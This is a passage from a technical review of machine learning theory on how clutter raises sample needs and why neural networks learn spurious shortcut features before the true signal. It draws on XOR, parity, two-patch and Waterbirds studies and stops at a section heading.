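Pawlowski and colleagues repeated the experiment with microscope images of lymph nodes from CAMELYON, a dataset for detecting the spread of breast cancer. They cropped the images so that the tumour filled a chosen share of the area. Accuracy was reasonable when that share was above 1% and poor below it. In a whole slide, cancer cells can occupy as little as a millionth of one percent.

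The smallest receptive field, 9 by 9 pixels, worked best here. Pawlowski and colleagues infer that most of the useful information is in the tissue's texture, and that larger regions let the network pick up more spurious correlations. At the smallest ratios, averaging and attention beat max-pooling, the opposite of the result for digits, though the researchers warn that the dataset was small.

The number of crops overstates how much data there was. Each tumour region supplied up to 50 crops, so at the smallest ratio, a training set's 1,488 positive crops came from only 33 tumour regions. If an irrelevant feature of the surrounding tissue appears in either all or none of a region's crops, its frequency among the positive crops has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, because only 33 independent cases determine it. With 1,488 independent crops, the standard deviation would be 1.3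 points. The test images also came from a different hospital than the training images, so distribution shift may explain part of the error.

Kong and Henao (2021), in *Efficient Classification of Very Large Images with Tiny Objects*, reduced the clutter instead of collecting more data. Their network uses a low-resolution copy of the image to select promising tiles, then processes a small part of each tile at full resolution. On crops of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in which tumour made up 0.1% to 1% of the image, it processed 30 pieces of 32 by 32 pixels, about 3% of the image. It reached 78.1% accuracy after training on 6,000 images, compared with 70.0% for the type of network that Pawlowski and colleagues had used, which processes the whole image.

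Information about the tumours' location also helped. Kong and Henao's network classified 82.6% of whole slides correctly when trained only on slide labels, and 90.8% when the training data also included outlines of the tumours. The outlines nearly halved the error with the same number of slides.

### Why halving the relevant share can quadruple the need

*A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula for how clutter affects a vision transformer, a different kind of network that divides an image into patches called tokens. The network in the paper has one attention layer, which replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, followed by two ordinary layers. Training adjusts the weights in this average.

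Each token is a slightly noisy copy of one of $M$ patterns, two of which are discriminative. Unlike in the max-pooling model, both can occur in the same image, and the more frequent one determines the label. Let $\alpha$ be the average share of tokens that show the winning pattern. If the noise and the errors of the initial network are small, the theorem guarantees zero test error once the number of training examples reaches the order of

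$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2}.$$

Halving the relevant share therefore quadruples the number of examples. A share of 1% instead of 10% needs 100 times as many.

Chance correlations may explain why the number of examples needed depends on the square of the share. Averaging over all tokens dilutes the discriminative pattern to a fraction $\alpha$. Chance differences between the classes shrink as $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of examples, so they fall below $\alpha$ once $m$ exceeds about $1/\alpha^2$.

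Training also concentrates the attention weights on the relevant tokens, which undoes much of the dilution. If the attention layer stays fixed at its initial values, the bound becomes $1/\alpha^4$, so halving the share multiplies it by 16. Both bounds are sufficient conditions, so a network might succeed with fewer examples. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the comparison is fair because they derived both bounds in the same way.

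The theorem also assumes that the initial network already maps the different patterns to nearly perpendicular directions, with an error of at most order $1/M$. This is closer to fine-tuning a pretrained network than to training one from scratch.

In simulations with 100 tokens per image, the number of examples needed did grow almost exactly as $1/\alpha^2$ with trained attention and as $1/\alpha^4$ without it. But Li and colleagues kept half of the tokens irrelevant, which limited $\alpha$ to between 25% and 50%. Lowering $\alpha$ therefore added tokens of the opposing discriminative pattern, and the simulations did not test the effect of more irrelevant tokens. They did vary the number of irrelevant tokens in an experiment with photographs. They placed small CIFAR-10 pictures on backgrounds of plants, so that about 66% of each image was relevant, and then removed background tokens. As they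 removed more, accuracy rose and fewer training images were enough to reach 77.5%.

The digit experiment covered too small a range of training set sizes to test a law of this kind. The share of the image that the 3 occupied varied by a factor of 256. An inverse-square law would require about 65,000 times as many images for the smallest share as for the largest, but the largest training set was only 16 times the size of the smallest. Under such a law, that increase would make up for only one step between canvas sizes.

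### When a network learns the signal and when it memorises noise

The two-patch models of Cao and Kou and their colleagues replace the clutter with random noise, which makes the competition between learning and memorising easier to follow. The signal patch is $\mu$ or $-\mu$, depending on the class. With a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$ in each of $d$ dimensions, the noise patch has a length of about $\sigma_p\sqrt d$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

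$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sigma_p\sqrt d}.$$

Cao and colleagues write every filter as the sum of its random starting value, a multiple of the signal, and a multiple of each training image's noise patch. The first multiple measures how well the filter has learned the signal, and the others measure how far it has memorised each image. At every gradient descent step, all $m$ images strengthen the filter's signal component, while only image $i$ strengthens the component for image $i$'s noise.

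The signal thus has an advantage of a factor $m$, but the noise patches are usually longer, and longer vectors produce stronger updates. Cao and colleagues use the activation $\max(0,z)^q$ with $q > 2$. With this function, the filter's response to a vector of length $L$ initially grows at a relative rate proportional to $L^q$. The signal takes off first if $m\lVert\mu\rVert^q$ exceeds $(\sigma_p\sqrt d)^q$, which is the same as

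$$m \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^q > 1,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. If $q = 3$ and the signal is a tenth as long as the noise, the threshold is on the order of 1,000 images. Above it, the filters learn the signal and memorise almost nothing. Below it, they memorise the noise and learn almost none of the signal. The training loss approaches zero in both cases, so it does not show which has happened.

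With the ordinary activation $\max(0,z)$, neither part shuts out the other. Kou and colleagues show that the signal part and the total memorised noise keep a ratio of order $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ throughout training. Once the network fits its training data, the signal part is of order $m\lVert\mu\rVert^2/(\sigma_p^2 d)$. The memorised noise is still there, but it responds to a new noise patch only through accidental overlaps. Each overlap is of order $1/\sqrt d$, and $m$ of them with random signs add up to about $\sqrt{m/d}$. The signal outweighs them when

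$$\frac{m\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma_p^2 d} > \sqrt{\frac md}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad m\lVert\mu\rVert^4 > \sigma_p^4 d.$$

This is the condition in their theorem, up to a constant. For a given signal and noise level, doubling the number of noise dimensions doubles the number of examples needed. Under Cao and colleagues' condition with $q = 3$, the same change multiplies the number of examples by about 2.8.

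Kou and colleagues tested the threshold with 20 training images, each with a 10% chance of having a wrong label. They varied $d$ from 100 to 1,100 and the signal length from 1 to 11. With $d = 100$ and a signal length of 5, the network fitted all its training data and still reached a test error of 10%, the lowest possible when 10% of labels are expected to be wrong. This case doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, because $d$ is smaller than the square of the number of images. The result therefore seems to hold under broader conditions than the proof covers.

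The threshold depends on the training method as well as the data. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* studies a case where the signal is weak and ordinary training would memorise the noise. If some labels are flipped at random during training, memorised noise still dominates the output at first. The flips then push the memorised parts back and forth, so they stop growing, while the signal part keeps growing until it determines the output.

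### Noise that differs between classes

Both two-patch models predict that when the signal is too weak, a network will memorise its training images and fail on new ones. In practice, large networks often memorise unusual training images and still do well on new ones. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2025) attributes this discrepancy to the assumption that noise has the same distribution in every class.

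In their model, the noise in class $k$ is $A_k\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a random vector and the matrix $A_k$ determines the directions in which the noise is strong. The quantity $\lVert A_k^\top A_j\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $A_k^\top A_j$, measures how much the noise of classes $k$ and $j$ overlaps. With $s$ training images in each class and a signal $u_k$, a network can succeed in two ways:

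| What the network uses | Condition, up to a constant | Images it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The signal | $s\lVert u_k\rVert^4 \ge \lVert A_k^\top A_j\rVert_F^2$ for every other class $j$ | All images of class $k$ |
| The shape of the noise | $\lVert A_k^\top A_k\rVert_F^2 \ge C\,\lVert A_k^\top A_j\rVert_F^2$ for every other class $j$, with $C$ large enough | Atypical images with strong class-specific noise |

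If neither condition holds, even approximately, the test error stays above a constant. The first condition reduces to that of Kou and colleagues when all classes have the same noise. The second condition does not contain $s$, so collecting more images of every class does not help meet it. Xu and Chen confirmed this in simulations with 10 to 200 images per class. When the noise differed enough between classes, accuracy was almost perfect even with a signal close to zero.

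In MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing the training images that contributed most to the variation within their class, such as scrawled digits, lowered test accuracy much more than removing typical ones.

Noise with a different shape in each class predicts the label, so it is no longer irrelevant, and these results do not show that irrelevant patterns are useful. If the difference is a stable property of the classes, memorising it helps. If it comes from how someone collected the training data, the noise is a shortcut pattern. The theorem does not guarantee accuracy on data collected differently, because its test images come from the training distribution.

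### Why the max-pooling bound does not grow with clutter

Under the max-pooling theorem, learning needs on the order of $d$ examples for any number of patches, but the networks in the digit experiment failed as clutter grew. These results are compatible because the theorem assumes a much easier kind of clutter.

Brutzkus and Globerson draw all irrelevant patterns from a fixed list of at most $d - 2$. Extra patches only repeat these patterns, and repeats don't change the output of max-pooling. With $d = 20$ and 400 patches, each of the 18 irrelevant patterns appears about 22 times per image, and the probability that an image lacks a particular one is about one in eight billion. Every irrelevant pattern is present in practically every image of both classes, so its presence can't correlate with the label even by chance. Handwritten digits, by contrast, vary, so an image with 400 of them contains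 many different shapes.

The theorem's patterns are also orthogonal, so a perfect detector for one never responds to another. A detector for a handwritten 3 will sometimes respond to a badly written 5 or 8. Max-pooling keeps the strongest response, so one such mistake anywhere in an image without a 3 can produce a false alarm. If mistakes are independent, the risk grows quickly with the number of digits:

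| Other digits beside the 3 | Object-to-image ratio | False alarms if the detector mistakes 1% of other digits | If it mistakes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.1% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 25 | 1.2% | 23% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 64% | 10% |
| 400 | 0.075% | 98% | 33% |

(The percentages account for the one extra non-3 digit in images without a 3.) To keep false alarms at 5% on the largest canvas, the detector can mistake only about one digit in 7,800 for a 3. Learning a detector this precise plausibly takes many more examples than learning to recognise a single digit. This explanation fits Brutzkus and Globerson's own experiment with noisy patterns, in which extra patches slightly hurt the convolutional network.

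In the theorem, class $-1$ also has a discriminative pattern, and a strong response to it can outweigh a weak false alarm. An image without a 3 has no such pattern, so the network has to rule out every digit in it.

How a network combines its patches also matters. The transformer of Li and colleagues averages over tokens, and the two-patch networks add up their responses to each patch, so irrelevant content can dilute or disturb the signal. With max-pooling, a detector that responds only to the discriminative pattern gives the same output no matter how many other patches the input contains.

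But the network first has to learn that detector. The theorem relies on some filters preferring the discriminative pattern to every irrelevant one before training starts. Because the list of patterns is fixed, the share of such filters doesn't fall as the number of patches grows. If an untrained filter responds to handwritten digits more or less at random, its strongest response on the largest canvas will be to the 3 in only about one in 401 images. Max-pooling passes the gradient only through the strongest response, so nearly all the early updates come from clutter. This may be why so many of Pawlowski and colleagues' networks could not fit their training images at the smallest ratios, a failure that the theorem's assumptions rule out.

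## Why does training often pick up the shortcut pattern first?

A network can learn a simple shortcut sooner than a handwritten 3, because a 3 is a combination of strokes, none of which identifies it alone, and the network has to assemble the combination before it can use it. Once the network has learned the shortcut, it makes few errors on aligned examples, and those errors were most of what would have driven it to learn the 3. The max-pooling model omits this difference in complexity because it treats both patterns as single fixed patches. In that model, a filter that matches the corner mark grows only 90% as fast as one that matches the 3, so the network should learn the shortcut second.

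### A label that depends on two inputs at once

LaBonte and Muthukumar's *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves a result of this kind. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label, $y = -x_1x_2$, is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two numbers, which is $+1$ if they differ and $-1$ if they are equal. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of examples, the counterexamples. In the corner mark example, $\lambda$ would be 0.05. The other $d-3$ numbers are random and irrelevant.

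Someone who saw only $x_1$ or only $x_2$ would get half the labels right, but the two together determine the label completely. The shortcut needs only one number and gives the right label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of cases.

The network has two layers and computes $f(x) = \frac1k\sum_i a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$, without patches or pooling. Each filter $w_i$ starts as a random vector of small length $\theta$, and each $a_i$ starts as $+\theta$ or $-\theta$. Four filters are enough for XOR: $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ with positive $a_i$, and $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ with negative $a_i$. The other coordinates of each filter are zero. Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers together, using a batch of new examples at each step.

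### The head start

At first, all outputs are close to zero and every example has the same influence on the update. One step then changes a filter's weight on the shortcut by about

$$\eta\, a\left(\tfrac12 - \lambda\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This doesn't depend on the filter's current weights, so training pushes every filter towards the shortcut from the first step.

The weight on $x_1$ changes by only about $-0.4\,\eta\, a\, w_2/\lVert w\rVert$, where $w_2$ is the filter's weight on $x_2$. This change depends on $w_2$ because $x_1$ is useless without $x_2$, so its weight can grow only if the filter already responds to $x_2$. In a random filter, a single weight is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ of the filter's length. With $d = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the changes are about $0.4\,\eta a$ in size for the shortcut and $0.04\,\eta a$ for $x_1$. With $d = 10{,}000$, the shortcut's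 change is a hundred times as large as that of $x_1$.

LaBonte and Muthukumar divide what follows into phases. In the first, which is very short, the sign of each filter's shortcut weight comes to match the sign of its $a$. A filter with positive $a$ is useful only if its shortcut weight is positive, but half of the filters start with the wrong sign. Their shortcut weights shrink to zero and then grow with the right sign. This takes on the order of $\sqrt{\log d / d}\,/\,\eta$ steps.

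Growth then becomes exponential. A larger shortcut weight makes the filter more useful, which increases $|a|$, and a larger $|a|$ makes the shortcut weight grow faster. The XOR weights also grow by a roughly constant percentage per step, but their initial push was smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. After about $\log\log d/\eta$ more steps, the shortcut weight is much larger than the rest of the filter, and the sign of the output equals $x_3$ on almost every input. Nothing has suppressed the XOR weights up to this point.

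### How a learned shortcut slows everything else

The suppression comes from the factor $g(x)$ in the update rule, which starts at $\tfrac12$ and falls towards zero on examples that the network classifies correctly and confidently.

The 1,000 digit images show the effect. If a network uses only the corner mark, its loss is lowest when the mark moves the output by $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$. Each of the 950 aligned images then has $g = 0.05$, and each of the 50 counterexamples has $g = 0.95$:

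| | Before training | After the network has learned the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Total $g$ of the 950 aligned images | 475 | 47.5 |
| Total $g$ of the 50 counterexamples | 25 | 47.5 |
| Net push towards the mark (difference) | 450 | 0 |
| Net push towards the digit (sum) | 500 | 95 |

The aligned images and the counterexamples now push the mark's weight in opposite directions with equal force, so it stops growing. Both groups still push the network towards the digit, but with only 19% of the original force. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive the general factor,

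$$4\lambda(1-\lambda),$$

for a network in which one part has learned the shortcut to this level and the rest still outputs almost nothing. The factor is 0.36 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 0.04 for $\lambda = 0.01$. With no counterexamples it is zero, and the network has no further reason to learn the digit.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a similar suppression occurs in the last phase of their analysis, which covers most of training. Let $\bar\gamma$ be the network's average output on aligned examples, with outputs toward the correct label counted as positive. The growth of the XOR weights is then at most proportional to $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, apart from a small extra term. The shortcut weight keeps growing, though more and more slowly, so the suppression strengthens over time.

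### The theorem

The main theorem covers networks trained for about $\log d/\eta$ steps, or slightly fewer if the initial weights are larger. With probability at least $1-d^{-C}$ for a large constant $C$, the network's accuracy is at least $1-d^{-C}$ on aligned examples and at most $d^{-C}$ on counterexamples. Its worst-group accuracy therefore approaches zero as $d$ grows, well below the accuracy of random guessing.

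The shortcut can dominate even when there is enough data to learn XOR. Margalit Glasgow had already proved that the same type of network learns XOR from about $d$ examples, up to powers of $\log d$, when the data contain no shortcut. With suitable initial weights, the shortcut dominates at that same sample size. With much smaller initial weights, the proof that the shortcut dominates requires far larger batches, so the network is trained on many times more examples than XOR alone would need and still doesn't learn it. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the small initial weights slow XOR learning further.

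The most important condition is that $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows, which does not give a cutoff for a particular $d$. Counterexamples can still be numerous in absolute terms. If $\lambda = 1/(\log d)^2$, for example, every batch contains more than $d$ of them. The proof requires the condition only in the last phase, to guarantee that the shortcut weight never starts to shrink. The earlier phases are the same when $\lambda$ is constant.

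The result describes the network at the end of that training period, and longer training could change the outcome. It also covers only two-layer networks, inputs of $\pm1$, fresh data at every step, and a single shortcut.

### What happens when counterexamples keep their share

In most real datasets, the share of counterexamples stays about the same as the data grow. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, where $\lambda$ is constant, but they simulated it with 100 inputs, 10 filters and batches of 5,000 examples. When $\lambda$ was large enough, the shortcut weights rose, then fell, and several filters began to learn XOR around step 500. In similar runs with 50 filters, the network eventually classified aligned examples and counterexamples perfectly.

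They also derive a formula for when XOR overtakes the shortcut in a single idealized neuron. The neuron starts with the shortcut fully learned and a small XOR weight $s_0$. The XOR weight catches up after a time

$$\tau^* = \frac{\ln(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/s_0)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^* = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

One unit of time is $1/\eta$ steps. The shortcut weight stays at $\sqrt{\gamma^*}$, where the pushes from aligned examples and counterexamples cancel. The numerator measures how far the XOR weight has to grow, and the denominator is its growth rate. The table gives the result for $s_0 = 0.001$, next to the slowdown implied by the factor of Qiu and colleagues:

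| Share of counterexamples $\lambda$ | Time $\tau^*$ | $\lambda\tau^*$ | Slowdown $\frac{1}{4\lambda(1-\lambda)}$ | $\lambda$ × slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.5 | 1.85 | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 84.3 | 0.84 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 570.6 | 0.57 | 250 | 0.25 |

With a fixed batch size, the number of examples seen is proportional to time, and the number of counterexamples is proportional to $\lambda$ times time. When counterexamples become a hundred times rarer, $\tau^*$ rises about 31-fold, but $\lambda\tau^*$ falls only by a factor of about three. The number of counterexamples seen therefore matters more than the total number of examples. The slowdown factor supports this more clearly, since its last column barely changes.

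The two calculations differ because the idealized neuron uses the same output weight $a$ for the shortcut and for XOR. When counterexamples are rare, the neuron learns a stronger shortcut, which increases $|a|$ and also speeds up XOR learning. In a full network, different neurons may learn the two patterns, in which case this benefit would mostly disappear.

The formula is not a prediction for a full network. It leaves out the growing XOR weight's effect on the outputs, which changes the crossing time by an amount that doesn't depend on $s_0$. It also leaves out the time the neuron needs to learn the shortcut. If the shortcut weight starts at 0.01, this adds roughly 11 to 13 units in all three cases, which is large for $\lambda = 0.1$ but negligible for $\lambda = 0.001$.

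### Gradient starvation

Before these proofs, *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gave the name gradient starvation to the idea that learning one pattern can remove the errors a network needs to learn another. In its simplified model, every example of a class contains one feature and only some also contain a second. The network learns the frequent feature quickly, which slows its learning of the rarer one.

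In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect with two curved, interlocking groups of points in a plane. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the groups slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, other optimisers and several standard forms of regularization (methods that discourage overfitting) did not restore the curved boundary.

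Under their definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger in the data lowers the network's response to the second at the end of training. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength share some of their training examples. The proof assumes that this overlap is small and approximates the network by a linear function of its weights, which suits very wide networks.

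Their experiments on larger tasks are harder to interpret. In Colored MNIST, the network has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Each image is red or green, and the colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. But a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit predicts the training label only 75% of the time. Even an ideal learner would follow the colour, so the low test accuracy doesn't show that starvation was the cause.

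A better test uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the network must recognise blond hair. Only 0.85% of the training images show blond men, so gender is a shortcut. Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 94.6% but only 40.4% on the worst group. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty that discourages large outputs, so that the network can't become very confident through the shortcut alone. Worst-group accuracy rose to 83.2%, although the penalty uses no information about gender. This supports their explanation, but they had to tune four settings of the penalty for this task.

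A network trained with the penalty still learns the shortcut. On coloured images with the digit removed, networks trained with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%, which means both had learned the colour. The network trained with the penalty was less confident about the colour, so the digit could outweigh it when both were present.

Starvation can also be useful when the strongest pattern is the discriminative one, because learning that pattern reduces the errors that would otherwise lead the network to memorise irrelevant patterns. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that this is one reason large networks overfit less than their size would suggest.

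### Simpler shortcuts cause longer delays

XOR is the parity of two inputs. Qiu and colleagues varied the difficulty of both patterns by using parities of more inputs, which give a weaker initial gradient. If the shortcut is a parity of $s$ inputs and the discriminative pattern is a parity of $c$ inputs, the shortcut's initial gradient is larger by a factor of about $n^{(c-s)/2}$, where $n$ is the input length. This estimate leaves out constants and assumes a strong shortcut. The shortcut's $\sqrt d$ times larger initial gradient in the XOR model fits this formula, with $c = 2$ and $s = 1$.

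The experiments used two-layer networks with 100 hidden units, trained on fresh data throughout. Simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the discriminative pattern more, because the network learned them earlier and spent more time with a reduced gradient. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the discriminative pattern caused a substantial delay.

The delay was small until the shortcut agreed with the label in about 80% of examples, then rose steeply. The factor $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ implies a similar curve, with learning taking 1.6 times as long at 80% agreement, 2.8 times at 90% and 25 times at 99%. Even at 99%, the network eventually learned the discriminative pattern perfectly.

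A network sometimes learns the shortcut and discriminative patterns together. Qiu and colleagues also used "staircase" functions, which depend on the sign of $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots$. A network can learn these one term at a time, since each term helps it find the next. With a shortcut staircase of seven inputs and a discriminative one of 14, the network learned both at the same time. Remedies that find counterexamples by stopping training early therefore miss many of them on such tasks. Staircases may resemble real images more closely than parities do, because a network can also recognise an object partially before recognising it fully.

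In the theory, the shortcut gets a head start in networks that begin with random weights. Qiu and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ordinary photographs could often represent the discriminative pattern from the outset, and that shortcuts of varying difficulty affected them less.

### Separate subnetworks

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with constant $\lambda$, the filters split into two groups, one with large XOR weights and small shortcut weights, and the other with the reverse. The XOR group was larger when counterexamples were more common. Qiu and colleagues saw the same split in their parity and staircase networks. Almost all the neurons that had learned the shortcut kept it, while others gradually learned the discriminative pattern. Neurons devoted to the shortcut may stop receiving gradient towards the discriminative pattern, so a small network could have too few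 neurons left to learn it.

It is harder to assign neurons to patterns in networks trained on images. Qiu and colleagues retrained only the last layer, once to predict the discriminative pattern and once to predict the shortcut, and found that few neurons had large weights both times. In their game-theory paper, Li and colleagues did something similar on a version of Colored MNIST in which 90% of the colours matched the label. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, the retrained layers used three to predict the digit and a different one to predict the colour. Li and colleagues used a penalty that favours small sets of neurons, so the low numbers partly reflect the method. The lack of overlap is more informative, but it is still weak evidence because it involves only four neurons in one network.

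The game-theory account assumes that the network contains separate discriminative and shortcut subnetworks. It treats each training example as a player that trains one of the two, with the drop in its own loss as the payoff. Examples tend to switch to whichever choice had the higher payoff in the previous round, with occasional random switches. Under further conditions, Li and colleagues prove that all examples end up training the shortcut subnetwork if each update uses the whole dataset, and the discriminative subnetwork if updates use small random batches.

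Their experiment gives this limited support. Test accuracy was 97.1% with full-batch training and 98.1% with batches of 128, but these scores don't measure reliance on colour because the test images had the same colour pattern as the training images. The gradient plots are better evidence, since they separated the images by colour after full-batch training and by digit after small-batch training. The theorem on XOR doesn't contradict this, even though it uses batches and the shortcut dominates. It covers a limited period of training from random weights, whereas the game starts with both subnetworks in place and continues indefinitely.

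### Why the shortcut remains

A network usually keeps the shortcut after it has learned the discriminative pattern. Qiu and colleagues could still detect a strong shortcut in the network's internal activity after long training, even with regularization. But a shortcut that agreed with the label in only about 60% of examples gradually faded.

Their formula for the loss helps to explain both results. Suppose the discriminative pattern moves the output by a fixed amount in the right direction, and training adjusts only how much the shortcut adds. At 95% agreement, the loss is lowest when the shortcut contributes 2.94 if the discriminative pattern contributes nothing, and 1.49 if it contributes 5. In the second case, counterexamples have an output of about 3.5 in the right direction, so the network classifies them correctly while still using the shortcut. At 60% agreement, the corresponding shortcut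 contributions are only 0.41 and about 0.2.

As the network becomes completely confident in the discriminative pattern, the best contribution tends to half its original value, although its effect on the loss keeps shrinking. This follows from solving the equation given by Qiu and colleagues, who write that the contribution tends to zero.

### Which claims have proofs

| Claim | Proof | Simulation or observation |
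|---|---|---|
| The network learns the shortcut first | For XOR with a one-input shortcut (LaBonte and Muthukumar) | Parities and Colored MNIST, but staircases show overlap |
| A learned shortcut slows the discriminative pattern | For XOR if $\lambda$ shrinks fast enough; for a network already split in two (Qiu and colleagues); for two features in a linearized network (Pezeshki and colleagues) | Parities and staircases |
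| The discriminative pattern catches up if $\lambda$ is constant | Only for one idealized neuron | Simulations with fresh data |
| Separate subnetworks form | None; Qiu and colleagues and Li and colleagues assume it in their theory | XOR, parities, staircases and some image tasks |
| The shortcut remains | Only for a network already split in two | Same simulations, except at low agreement |

Evidence on photographs is mostly observational. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) tracked a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The part of the output that came from the background settled much faster than the part that came from the bird. The paper also proves that training picks up the shortcut first, but only for a linearized network and a simplified data model.

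In all the accounts, a learned shortcut reduces the gradient for the discriminative pattern, but they differ on whether the network still learns that pattern later. In the simulations with fresh data it often does, because every batch brings new counterexamples that the network can get right only by learning the discriminative pattern. With a fixed dataset, it can memorise the counterexamples instead. Li and colleagues point out that colour alone can't fit all the training images, so a network that relies on colour must also fit noise in the individual images. Once it has memorised the counterexamples, their errors vanish too, and little gradient remains for learning the digit. This may be why Qiu and colleagues found that shortcuts that only delay learning with unlimited data also lower the final accuracy when data are limited.

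## Which of two predictive patterns does a network prefer?

When two patterns predict the label, a network can use either or both. A network prefers one pattern if its output depends more on that pattern than on the other. This preference depends on availability as well as predictivity, so a network can prefer a highly available pattern even when the other predicts the label better.

### Setting predictivity and availability separately

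Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could set each property on its own. Every example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut pattern and $z_c$ for the discriminative ("core") pattern. A random generator draws each number $z_i$ from a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_i$ and variance 1, so its sign is a guess at the label. The pattern's predictivity is the probability that this guess is right,

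$$\rho_i = \Phi(\mu_i),$$

where $\Phi(\mu)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $\mu$. A predictivity of 90% needs $\mu_i = 1.28$, and 85% needs $\mu_i = 1.04$.

The network's input is a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The amplification $\alpha_i$ determines how much of the input comes from each pattern. It stands for properties such as an object's size in an image or the number of times a pattern repeats. A second control, nesting, passes a pattern through several random nonlinear layers before adding it to the input. The more layers there are, the more steps the network has to undo to recover the pattern.

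Within each class, $z_s$ and $z_c$ have a correlation of 0.6, so even the best classifier makes some use of the shortcut. When the discriminative pattern is 90% predictive and the shortcut is 85% predictive, the best classifier gives $z_s$ about 40% as much weight as $z_c$. This raises its accuracy from 90% to only 90.7%. Amplification doesn't change the best rule, because a classifier can compensate by giving an amplified pattern a smaller weight.

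Hermann and colleagues measured how far a network departs from this rule. They tested it on a grid of $n = 900$ combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$ and recorded a decision $\hat y_i$ for each, 1 for class $+1$ and 0 for class $-1$. They then calculated

$$\text{reliance} = \frac2n\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right),$$

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{network}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

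Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut, $-1$ for one that uses only the discriminative pattern, and 0 for one that uses both equally. At 90% and 85%, the optimal classifier's reliance is about $-0.67$, so a network that used both patterns equally would have a bias of 0.67. A smaller positive bias means the network relies on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does, but less than it relies on the discriminative pattern.

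### Amplification, depth and nonlinearity

In the main experiment, Hermann and colleagues trained fully connected networks with eight layers of 128 units on 3,200 examples. They kept the discriminative pattern's predictivity at 90%, varied the shortcut's predictivity and the amplification ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$, and averaged the results over ten runs. When both patterns predicted the label equally well, the networks preferred the more amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even if it was less predictive.

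Deeper networks had a larger bias when the shortcut predictivity was 85% and the amplification ratio was 64. In two-layer networks with an amplification ratio of 32 and equal predictivities, the common nonlinear activations ReLU (the function $\max(0,z)$) and tanh both produced more bias than a linear activation. Linear networks were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to create a bias.

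A smaller experiment, with three runs per setting, tested the effect of nesting one pattern behind several nonlinear layers. When both patterns were amplified equally, the networks preferred the one in plain form.

In the digit images with a corner mark, amplification favours the 3 because the mark covers fewer pixels, but nesting favours the mark because it is easier to recover. The experiments don't show how much amplification is needed to offset a given amount of nesting.

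### Large objects and backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues next turned the two hidden numbers into the colours of a circle and a square, placed at random in an image. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, to predict the label from these images. When the colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network was biased towards it even when its colour was less predictive.

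This may explain why networks often classify photographs by their backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object. To test this explanation, the researchers used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. The training label matched the bird in 99% of images, and they varied how often it matched the background. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched images fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. In CelebA, smiling had a similar effect on networks trained to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive.

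They then changed the background's availability while keeping its predictivity the same. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background, blurring it, adding noise to it and taking away its colour each made ResNet-18 rely more on the bird. Enlarging the bird changes the availability of both patterns, but the other changes affect only the background. Pretraining reduced the problem, but the manipulations still affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which the researchers trained only a new last layer.

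### Why the kernel analysis separates ReLU from linear networks

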